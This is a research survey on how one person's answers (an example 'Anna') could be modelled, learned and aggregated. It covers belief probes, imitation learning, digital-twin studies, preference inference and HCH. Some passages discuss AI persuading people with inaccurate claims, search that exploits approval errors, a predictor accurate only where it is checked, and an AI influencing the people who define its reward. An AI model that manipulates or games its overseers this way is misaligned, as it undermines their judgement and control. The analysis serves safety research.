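Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts stating that a character believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red. They searched for a small part of the network's activations that they could copy from one text into another to change the answer. The same part held both the believed and the real colour, since a component trained on belief questions also controlled the answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect. A different component, active where the question ends, selected which of the two colours the model output.

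In every test, copying that second component across switched the answer between the real colour and the believed one, without carrying over any colour from the source text. Removing it in one model cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero. So the model keeps the character's belief separate from reality, but it rereads the text to get the colour when asked. Designers who wanted to point to "what this character thinks" would have to point to a process rather than a stored list of opinions.

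In those texts, the belief is stated or follows from what the character saw. H requires a prediction from general knowledge about a person. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) came closer to that in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They studied ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented characters from past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements the person would have believed and 120 the person would have rejected. A probe separated the two groups with 95.2% accuracy. The direction it used in the network was almost unrelated to the direction that separates true from false statements, with a cosine of −0.003, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

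This is weaker evidence for a representation of Darwin than it looks. Another language model wrote the statements, and nobody could check them against Darwin's own answers. Its instructions required outdated theories and misconceptions in one group but allowed invented historical events in the other. The two groups' topics matched, but a probe might separate outdated theories from inventions without representing any particular person.

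The same experiments tested whether playing a character changes what the model treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character, after which it adopted the character's identity 98% of the time. The character's false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the model's "false" region towards its "true" one, and the model, when challenged, defended them only 14% of the time. With a more intensive method of character training, the beliefs moved 12% of the way and the model defended them 62% of the time. How well a model separates a person's opinions from its own therefore depends on its training.

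Conversation may also blur the separation. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe that researchers fitted to a small model's first answer and kept fixed when the user spoke again. The probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. The paper also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion shifted another's representation of whether a statement was true. If Anna's letters say often enough that the closure will ruin the shops, a model that reads them may come to represent this as true instead of as something Anna thinks.

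None of these experiments compares a model's representation of a living person with that person's own answers, and their stimuli are mostly very simple. Steele and colleagues found that the selecting component still worked in one model when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced", which is encouraging. But they used a few sentence patterns and mostly colours, in models far smaller than the best current ones. They also cite Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that earlier models could fail such tests after changes that wouldn't alter a person's answer.

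Even a change of format can make a probe fail. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain sentences and applied it to the same kind of sentence in a chat format. It still ranked a true statement above a false one in about 92% of pairs in a late layer, but did no better than chance in some middle layers. Further training can also move the direction that represents truth. After the intensive character training, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.40 with the old one, an angle of about 66 degrees. If a definition pointed to a fixed direction for Anna's opinions, that direction could likewise stop representing them after an update, and the designers would have to find the right one again.

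A model may represent Anna's view of the closure separately from its own and still be wrong about what she would write in reply to four hundred pages of traffic statistics. Success with coloured cups gives little reason to trust its prediction in that case. Designers would have to test the model on long and unusual messages by sending some to Anna and waiting for her replies.

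## Learning the function from observed answers

Designers can use Anna's replies to train a program as well as to test one. With enough replies, they can fit a program directly, without scanning her brain or finding her inside a model of the world. Whether this works depends on what they can infer from the answers they collected about the ones they didn't.

### What a list of answers leaves open

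Suppose Anna could receive only 1,000 different messages, each asking a yes/no question, and always gave the same answer to the same message. If she has answered 20 of them, 2^980 functions fit her answers, and exactly half of those functions return "yes" for any given unanswered message. Even after 999 answers, two functions remain, one returning "yes" for the last message and the other "no". The observed answers alone don't determine the missing ones, so learning H requires an assumption about how the two are related.

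We usually assume that the observed messages and the messages we care about are random draws from the same source. If a program correctly predicts Anna's replies to 300 randomly drawn messages that it wasn't trained on, it probably errs on less than 1% of messages from that source, because a program with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. This holds however strange Anna's function is, but it leaves the program almost untested on rare kinds of message.

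Designers can also assume smoothness, meaning that similar messages get similar replies. Anna's answer about Saturdays would then be evidence about Sundays. But "similar" is hard to define. Changing "close" to "open" alters one word of the question and reverses her answer. Her answer also changed when an e-mail asked about the same policy but described it as giving the street back to pedestrians.

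A prior can also help choose between functions that fit the observed answers equally well. Solomonoff's prior favors shorter programs, but his error bound covers only messages that somebody actually sends. A more practical prior comes from other people's answers. If Anna opposes pedestrian streets, and nine in ten people who oppose them also oppose speed cameras, we can predict before asking her that she probably does too. Language models learn many such regularities from text, so they may need only a few of Anna's answers to predict many others. But the less a program has learned about Anna herself, the more its predictions reflect what people like her would say.

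Each of Anna's replies comes from a different snapshot of her, so a program that doesn't take her recent history as an input learns an average over those snapshots.

### Checking one answer in a hundred

Christiano's scheme in *implementing our considered judgment* is meant to make the assumption about a common source true. It uses a program, Predict, that is very good at continuing any sequence of observations. The machine keeps a log of questions and the person's answers. To answer a new question, it adds the question to the log and has Predict continue. Since the person's own answer always follows a question in the log, a good continuation is what the person would have answered.

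In 1% of cases, the machine also generates a training question, the person answers it, and both go into the log. Christiano lets the person consult the machine's other answers while working, which idealises the result. To learn an unidealised H, Anna should work alone, without seeing the machine's prediction before she replies. Christiano also assumes a source of randomness that Predict can't anticipate. Without it, a program could be accurate in the cases that somebody checks and inaccurate in the rest.

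In his first version, the training question is a random file, which is nearly always gibberish. Suppose, very generously, that one random file in 100,000 makes sense. If the machine answers 1,000 questions a day, Anna gets about ten training questions a day and sees a sensible one about once every 27 years. The log would therefore contain almost nothing to correct the program's answers about the high street.

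The repair is to have Predict generate the training questions too. The machine now writes a 0 or a 1 before each entry in the log. A question and the person's answer follow a 0, while a question without an answer follows a 1. With Anna working alone, each check runs as follows:

1. The machine answers the user's question by prediction, as before.
2. It writes a 1 and lets Predict continue, which produces a question of the kind that users ask.
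3. Anna answers that question.
4. A coin toss decides what the machine keeps. On heads, it logs a 0, the training question and Anna's answer. On tails, it logs a 1 and the user's question.

The tails entries train Predict on what users ask, and the heads entries train it on what Anna answers. If Predict imitates the users well, Anna's training questions have the same distribution as the real ones, so a program that does badly on real questions also does badly in training. When Anna works alone, it is even simpler to send her 1% of the users' real questions. Using Predict to produce the questions seems to matter mainly in Christiano's own version, where the person's consultations generate further questions that no user asked.

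Even with the repair, rare questions get almost no checks. At 1,000 questions a day, a kind of question that makes up one in a million arrives about every three years, but Anna answers one only about every 270 years. Messages that someone finds by searching for a particular effect on Anna come from a different source.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when its evidence doesn't settle the answer. A lottery, by contrast, doesn't take into account how much the machine already knows. Earlier theory assumed that the situation can restart after a mistake, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. The paper drops that assumption and gives the example of an e-mail exchange between a sales representative and a client, which can't restart.

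The imitator starts with a list of models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the person answers. It then takes seriously only the top models. Going down the list from the most probable, a model counts if its weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. For each possible answer, the imitator uses the *lowest* probability that any top model gives. Suppose three top models give "against" 95%, 90% and 80%, and "for" 5%, 10% and 20%. Then

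P(imitator answers "against") = 0.80

P(imitator answers "for") = 0.05

P(imitator asks Anna) = 1 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.15.

When a message about Sundays arrives, one top model might give "against" a probability of 95% while another gives it 5%. The lowest probabilities that the top models give each of the two answers then add up to only 0.10, so the imitator asks Anna 90% of the time. Her observed answers still don't determine which model is right, but the imitator usually asks her instead of guessing.

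Let w be the prior weight of the model that describes the person correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays among the top ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also prove an upper limit on how much the imitator asks. If θ is the probability that it asks at a given step and |A| is the number of possible answers, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

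The right-hand side is finite, so the questions must become rarer. As long as the correct model stays among the top ones, the imitator's probabilities converge to the person's in the same sense. An event that would be extremely unlikely if the person acted throughout also stays unlikely when the imitator acts, although the upper bound on its probability falls very slowly as the event gets rarer under the person.

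In their toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator chooses among about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which call for a recommendation, it asked her about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. The method can therefore work far better than the proof guarantees, but the guarantee alone has no practical value even in a case this small.

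It also has conditions that would be hard to meet with Anna. One of the models must describe her exactly, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often infeasible. The designers must set α well below w, but they can only estimate w. The stronger results also require that the world and the person respond to a reply in the same way whoever wrote it. Anna might well answer differently after learning that a machine has been writing in her name.

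The theorems cover only the history that occurs, so they don't directly apply to messages nobody sends. But designers can compute how much the top models disagree about such a message. If one of the top models is correct, a large disagreement means that the record doesn't yet determine that row of H, and a small one means that the imitator's probabilities are close to Anna's.

### What 85% accuracy means

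The most quoted result for how well machines predict real people's answers is 85%. This figure is normalised because people don't always give the same answer twice. Researchers divide a program's accuracy for Anna by her *test-retest reliability*, which is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. If a program predicts 68% of her answers correctly and she repeats 80% of her own, its normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85, even though it gets nearly a third of her answers wrong.

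A program's accuracy can also exceed the person's consistency. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of answering "no" each time she is asked a yes/no question, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a program that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.9 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10, even though it always returns the same answer, while H returns probabilities.

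*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% comes from simulations of 1,052 Americans based on two-hour interviews, and that simulations using only demographic facts reached about 70% on the same normalised scale. The current version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), replaces the original language model with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life and views, producing about 6,500 words per person. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave the model each participant's material and had it answer 150 of the survey's questions as that person. They removed questions that duplicated the interview, and they never gave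 the model the person's answer to the question it was predicting.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Divided by retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |
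| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

Always choosing the most common answer gets a normalised score of 0.75 without distinguishing one person from another, so it is better to look at the gap between 59.3% and 79.5%. Interview and survey answers together close about two-thirds of that gap, while demographics close almost none of it. This is good evidence that a model can use what a person has said to predict other things that person will say.

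Part of the gain comes from finding answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell by only about two points, so the model may not need a very detailed description of a person for questions of this kind.

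The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, which was no better than predicting the sample's mean choice for everyone (0.28). When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. H covers messages that ask Anna to divide £10 as well as those that ask for her opinion, so predicting opinions accurately isn't enough to show that a simulation matches the whole function. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after the study was designed and its data collected.

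### The town's average and Anna's difference from it

Suppose 60% of the town opposes the closure. A program that returns 60% has predicted the town's overall rate of opposition exactly, but it would return the same figure for Anna, her sister and the cyclist next door.

Machines can already predict a population's answers fairly well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the predicted distribution to match the real one. Its system misplaced about 4.5% of answers on new questions from surveys it had trained on. Using the national figure for every group misplaced 5.6%, so most of the accuracy didn't require predicting how groups differ. In another test, on opinion surveys, the system got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference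 as half right. The system uses no interviews or individual records, so it gives no evidence about H for a particular person.

The largest test on individuals, from Columbia University, builds on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. Researchers give one person's answers to a language model and call the result that person's *digital twin*. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the first test of these twins reported 72% accuracy, or 88% after normalisation, but didn't compare them with simpler predictions.

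Peng and his co-authors invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. The researchers scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629, so a figure of 75% is hard to interpret without a baseline.

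Accuracy alone doesn't show how well predictions capture differences between people. Suppose Anna rates a proposal 2 out of 7 and her sister rates it 4. Predicting 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 for Anna and 5 for her sister, but the second pair of predictions gets the difference between them right. Correlation across people measures how well predictions track such differences. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. The twins do capture some of how individuals differ, but a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

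The twins' average answers were also off by about a third of the standard deviation of people's answers. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the typical error from estimating the average by asking ten people. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to represent. If Anna has an unusual opinion, such a twin tends to replace it with a more ordinary one.

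Park and colleagues found the opposite with their richest simulations, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The two studies used different models, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation in any of their set-ups was 0.23. Park's simulations predicted answers to a general survey partly from answers to other questions in the same survey, whereas the Columbia studies deliberately tested new topics.

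### New kinds of stimulus

Most of H's table consists of messages unlike any that Anna has answered, so a model's success on familiar questions is weak evidence that it has learned the rest of the table. For example, people tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins in the Columbia studies showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suggest that the classic result was in the model's training data, in which case the twins were reproducing the literature instead of predicting the person.

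The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people did not. If a person would write "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, such a twin would write "Canberra". This unintentionally idealises the person, and a more knowledgeable model may do so even more unless its designers train it to reproduce mistakes.

Centaur is a model built to predict behaviour across many kinds of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They described it in *Centaur* (2024), a version of which was published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The model takes the experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, but no biography, and gives probabilities for the next choice.

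The researchers scored these probabilities by their logarithms, which suits H better than counting correct guesses. For participants not in its training data, Centaur gave the actual choices a geometric average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur still predicted choices better when an experiment's story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two.

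The most distant test was of logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. On items based on an American law school admission test, the probability rose from 15% for Llama to 19% for Centaur. That exam's questions normally have five options. If the experiment kept all five, spreading the probability evenly over them would give 20%, so Centaur did no better than guessing.

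Critics have also questioned what Centaur's successes show. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole sequence of choices. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, after the better machine becomes the worse one. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, but it never switches when it has to produce the sequence from its own previous choices.

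When Centaur ran on its own choices in such a task, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. It had predicted the next choice better than Llama, but Llama's simulated behaviour looked more like the target behaviour. The target data came from a mathematical model rather than people, which weakens the comparison. But Centaur also departed from human behaviour in a second gambling task with data from people, on which Binz and colleagues had reported a good match. On a card-sorting test outside its training, a specialised model predicted and simulated behaviour better than Centaur did.

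This matters for H whenever the answer is long, because each word in a letter depends on the ones before it. A program that writes a letter for Anna has to continue from its own words. One unlikely phrase can leave it continuing a letter that Anna would never have begun, and there is little in her real letters to guide the next words. Cohen and colleagues cite a bound for the same effect in imitation learning, where an error rate of ε per action may lead to a total error over T actions that grows as T²ε instead of Tε. For 20 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 0.4 expected errors instead of 0.02.

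Another criticism is that Centaur may not respond to the stimulus at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to choose "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did in all four, though less well than with the original instructions. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat the specialised models in two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on patterns in people's choices instead of understanding the task.

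The test with the false order is less damaging than it sounds, because the transcript shows a participant who plainly isn't pressing "J" every time, and a good predictor should therefore disregard the order. The other results are more worrying for anyone who wants H, because a program can predict well from the pattern of someone's past choices and still have learned little about how the answer would change with the question. Science (2025) also reported complaints that Centaur recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can, which an accurate model of ordinary people wouldn't do.

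Some objections to Centaur matter less here, since a black box is good enough for H. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that Centaur is a step towards a general theory of the mind, but grants that its predictions may keep improving.

Better models have not yet closed the gap for new stimuli. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reanalyses the Twin-2K data and cautions that a test on existing data can't show that twins will generalise to new concepts or future interventions. It recommends collecting human answers on the new subject whenever possible and including them in the cost. Predictions for populations have progressed further. In the European study, Claude Opus 5.5 misplaced 3.3% of answers to new questions after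 seeing a few examples, compared with 4.7% for the specialised system.

Nearly all of these measurements use short questions with a fixed set of answers. A survey item takes seconds to read and has perhaps five options, while the traffic file takes Anna the whole hour and she can reply in her own words.

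## What unidealised answers can be used for

Someone who solved all these problems and could look up any value of H might still not know what Anna wants. They would know exactly what she would write in reply to any message, but those replies include mistakes, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, and the harsh verdicts she gives when she has skipped breakfast.

### Answers and preferences

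*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) examines what a machine can infer about a person's preferences from what that person would do in every situation. The machine tries to split this behaviour into two parts. One is a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The other is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the person if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly this behaviour.

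Many pairs do. Anna's answers about the high street fit all of these:

| What Anna wants | How she chooses her answers |
|---|---|
| The street open to cars | Sensibly, with ordinary human mistakes |
| The street closed to cars | The same way, but always against her own wishes |
| Nothing | She gives these answers whatever she wants |
| To give exactly the answers she gives | Perfectly |
| To avoid giving those answers | She always picks what she wants least |

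A preference for short programs doesn't remove the silly explanations. Any pair that fits Anna becomes a program for H if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for H. Each of the last three rows needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is about as short as a pair can be. The second row is the first with a minus sign in front of both parts. If the two signs add three bits, the first row is only eight times as probable as the second under the universal prior. No further answer from Anna can change that ratio, because both rows predict the same reply to every message.

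Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, since it has to specify how large each of a person's mistakes is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. The problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture. These results all assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program.

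H includes Anna's reply to "Do you want the street open to cars?", and she would write "yes". To infer that she wants it open, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wants, because a woman who always acts against her wishes would write "yes" if she wanted it closed. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind *normative*, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's preferences. This one is mild and nearly everyone accepts it, but it has to come from outside H.

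Knowing more about the planner helps, but not always enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under the most common models of how people choose, and how far a person can depart from a model before it leads to false conclusions. Someone who discounts the future *exponentially* cuts the value of a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay, whereas someone who discounts it *hyperbolically* minds waiting from today until tomorrow much more than waiting from day 100 until day 101. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), observing a hyperbolic discounter can leave their rewards too ambiguous to predict what they would do if they discounted exponentially. So if Anna discounts hyperbolically,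 even a complete record of her behaviour may not determine what she would choose without that impatience.

Some definitions of value bring it much closer to H. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines how much a person values an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. If a message can stand in for the encounter, we can find Anna's values by looking up her judgements in H. But a written description is a poor substitute for some outcomes. Anna might dislike a description of a street without cars and still enjoy the street itself.

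Anna's judgements also depend on her beliefs. If she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and she rates having flu at −50, the vaccine is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 points to her. If she thinks it does nothing, it is worth zero to her, however much she dreads flu. An answer of "I don't want it" could come from that belief or from not minding flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines should represent these links between values, because they are lost when each outcome gets only a single score. We can find them in H by asking Anna what she thinks the vaccine does and how bad flu would be.

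Someone still has to decide what to do when the belief is false. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who wants to smoke only because they wrongly think it barely affects their health, and he leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. An unidealised H returns "yes" to the offer of a cigarette. It also returns whatever the person would write after reading the medical evidence, but it doesn't specify which answer should count.

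A person's answers can conflict even when the person has no false beliefs. Anna might prefer closing the street to widening the pavements, widening the pavements to building a car park, and building a car park to closing the street. Any ranking of the three plans must contradict at least one of her answers, and H doesn't determine which. Anyone deriving a utility function from H must therefore add a rule for resolving conflicts, and different rules can produce different utility functions from the same answers.

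### Combining many answers

Anna has an hour to answer, but she would need more than 13 hours to read four hundred pages of statistics at 500 words a page. Forty copies of her, all from the same snapshot, could instead read ten pages each and write 100-word summaries. Another copy could then read all the summaries in 16 minutes and still have time to reply, so no copy would work for longer than an hour. The weakness is that a figure on page 3 may matter only because of a figure on page 390, and no copy sees both unless the summaries mention them.

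Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* takes this idea to its limit. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title. A human answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers the human's own questions by perfectly imitating what the human would do if asked them. The imitated human can consult the same machine, and so on without end. We can build up to it in stages:

H₀(Q) = Anna's reply to Q without help

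Hₖ₊₁(Q) = Anna's reply to Q when she can put questions to Hₖ.

If Anna asks ten questions at each stage, H₆ uses 1,111,111 hours of her work, or about 127 years. HCH has no bottom stage, so it has to be defined by an equation, J = R[J] from *implementing our considered judgment*, where J is the function Anna consults and R[J] returns what she then writes.

Such a J always exists if its answers can be random. Suppose Anna is asked "Will J answer 'no' to this question?", consults J, and writes the opposite of J's answer. No fixed answer satisfies the equation. But if J answers "yes" with probability p, Anna writes "yes" with probability 1 − p, which equals p when p is one half. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution of this kind for all the questions at once.

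Chess shows how much J could add, since Anna needs to know only the rules. When asked whether White can force a win from a position where it is White's move, she uses J to answer the same question for every position White can reach in one move, and writes "yes" if any of J's outputs is "yes". When it is Black's move, she does the same for every position Black can reach, and writes "yes" only if all the outputs are "yes". If the position is checkmate, she answers without using J. Anna's answer for a position is correct whenever J's outputs for the positions one move later are correct, so her answers are correct first for positions at the end of the game, then for earlier ones, back to the opening.

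However, positions can repeat. If each of two positions leads to the other, J can consistently output "win" for both, even though the game would cycle between them and end in a draw. Christiano notes that the definition needs care here. One solution is to include in each question the number of moves left before the game counts as a draw, so that no question leads back to itself.

J as a whole idealises Anna's judgement, but every step in it is an unidealised answer. In each call she starts from the same snapshot, with the same knowledge, temper and deadline. The program that answers her questions is part of the stimulus, so it gives her more help without making her wiser, as a staff lent by the council would.

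The function therefore includes Anna's errors too. If she misreads a chess position 5% of the time by chance, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If she would wrongly write "Sydney" 95% of the time, the same vote raises that to 99.3%. Copies can correct a shared mistake only by doing something different, such as asking J how to check the answer. Christiano compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where a check helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces. He expects a careful person to manage this, but calls that an intuition.

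The equation can also have bad solutions. Suppose there were a text V that made anyone who read it reply with V. If J returned V to every question, Anna would consult J, read V and write V, so J = R[J] would hold. Christiano thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely, because Anna can answer some questions without consulting J and perhaps no such text exists. He also expects that enough scrutiny at each step would catch partial failures. If scrutiny couldn't catch them, he would allow only chains of questions that end. That rule seems safer in any case, because V could then appear only if some copy of Anna wrote it without having read it first.

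Another objection is that the person may not be capable enough. A four-year-old who could consult J would still play terrible chess. Christiano replies that people above some threshold of ability may be able to find good methods by asking for them. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and, given a few days, can use the reply. He grants that his own judgement wouldn't be reasonable either if he had only a few seconds for each answer. Nobody has shown where the threshold lies, or that Anna's one hour is enough to reach it. If there is no threshold, Christiano thinks the child's failure is strong evidence that adults will fail too, though an adult's considered judgement might still be much wiser than the adult.

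Real systems could only approximate HCH. One version replaces the perfect imitation with a program's prediction of what a person consulting that same program would write, so it can never be more capable than the program. According to Arbital, a person who treats the program's replies with more suspicion gets less done but is more likely to end up with answers that reflect their own interests. Arbital leaves open whether a prudent person can avoid this trade-off.

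### Asking and searching

Anna's staff of copies could also hold a tournament among ten million plans for the high street. They would compare the plans in pairs and keep the better of each pair, leaving one plan after 24 rounds. Christiano points out that this reduces finding the best plan to reliably telling which of two plans is better. He also warns that such a search may find a solution that is very persuasive but not accurate.

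Imagine that one file in a million describes a bad plan in a way that wins Anna's approval by mistake. If somebody sends her a file at random, the risk is negligible. If a machine goes through ten million files, it should expect to find about ten such mistakes, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

The risk of choosing a bad plan depends on how the machine chooses. If one file in a thousand describes a good plan that Anna would approve, the ten million files also contain about 10,000 of those. A machine that picked an approved file at random would choose a bad one only about 0.1% of the time. But a machine that picks the file with the highest score may well choose a bad one every time, since a description that doesn't have to be true can make a plan sound better. Searching only 5,000 files gives a 99.3% chance of including a good plan and a 0.5%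 chance of including a bad one that Anna would approve. A short search is therefore much safer here than a long one, even though H is the same in both.

Machines can already choose words that change people's answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. In the first study, AI systems moved the ratings by about 13 points more than a chat about something else did. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate study, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional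 canvassers did.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so searching for a file that Anna would approve of would do little to ensure that the file is true.

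These are average effects, and about half of the opponents still didn't support the policy afterwards, so the experiments don't show that Anna would approve anything if given the right file. The shift also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about Anna's lasting opinions, but H returns what she writes within the hour, when the effect is strongest.

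None of the persuaders in these experiments could look up a person's response function. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI can write many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. With H, a machine could look up Anna's response to every candidate without her knowing. Research on tailoring messages to individuals doesn't settle how much this would add. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results: one study found messages tailored to a psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. But such a profile contains far less information than H.

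The danger grows if a machine searches at every stage of HCH. In the version Arbital calls max-HCH, a learning algorithm produces whatever output gets the highest score from a human who can consult the same system. Every reply Anna reads while deciding on a score is then also the result of a search for her approval. Having HCH do the scoring instead seems much more likely to produce good actions, but training for it lacks feedback, just as training for H does.

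Christiano would have the person ask J, before reading an answer, whether looking at it might lead to a mistake. Copies of Anna would have to look at the answer to find out, but they could divide it up so that none of them reads enough to be persuaded. A simpler precaution is to prevent the machine that searches for plans from choosing how they are worded. If the council's clerk describes every plan on the same one-page form, the machine can still search for plans that look good on the form, but not through millions of ways to praise them.

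### Influence without a message

An AI might affect the answers without choosing any stimulus. In Christiano's 2012 post, a person at a terminal defines the number that the AI tries to raise. One reader worried that the AI could get this person to choose a definition that makes the number easy to raise. The two would not need to communicate, because a person who models the AI is already responding to its dispositions. The reader came to see this as a strong argument against the whole approach.

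Another participant replied that the hypothetical person should produce the result without any input from the AI. The people would then have to keep the AI out, which reverses the usual idea of confining an AI so that it can't influence people outside. On this view, the objection adds no new problem, because simulating the AI at the terminal is dangerous in the same way as running any other untrustworthy AI there.

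The number has to depend on the AI's behaviour, or the AI would have no reason to behave well. The participants therefore said the AI should control the number without controlling the people who write the rule for calculating it, just as a student's answers should determine the mark but not the marking scheme. This distinction seems right, but it is hard to enforce on people who can run any program they like. One participant suspected that Christiano expected those people to blur the distinction deliberately once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

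A later post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, claimed to have a new objection based on threats. It didn't spell out the argument because the forum had banned the subject, but it reported that Christiano agreed the objection was serious. One reply was that threats are a problem for many kinds of AI, not only those whose goals are defined indirectly. Another was that the outcome depends on how the hypothetical people reason, and that they could notice the danger as easily as the commenters had and refuse to bargain until they understood it.

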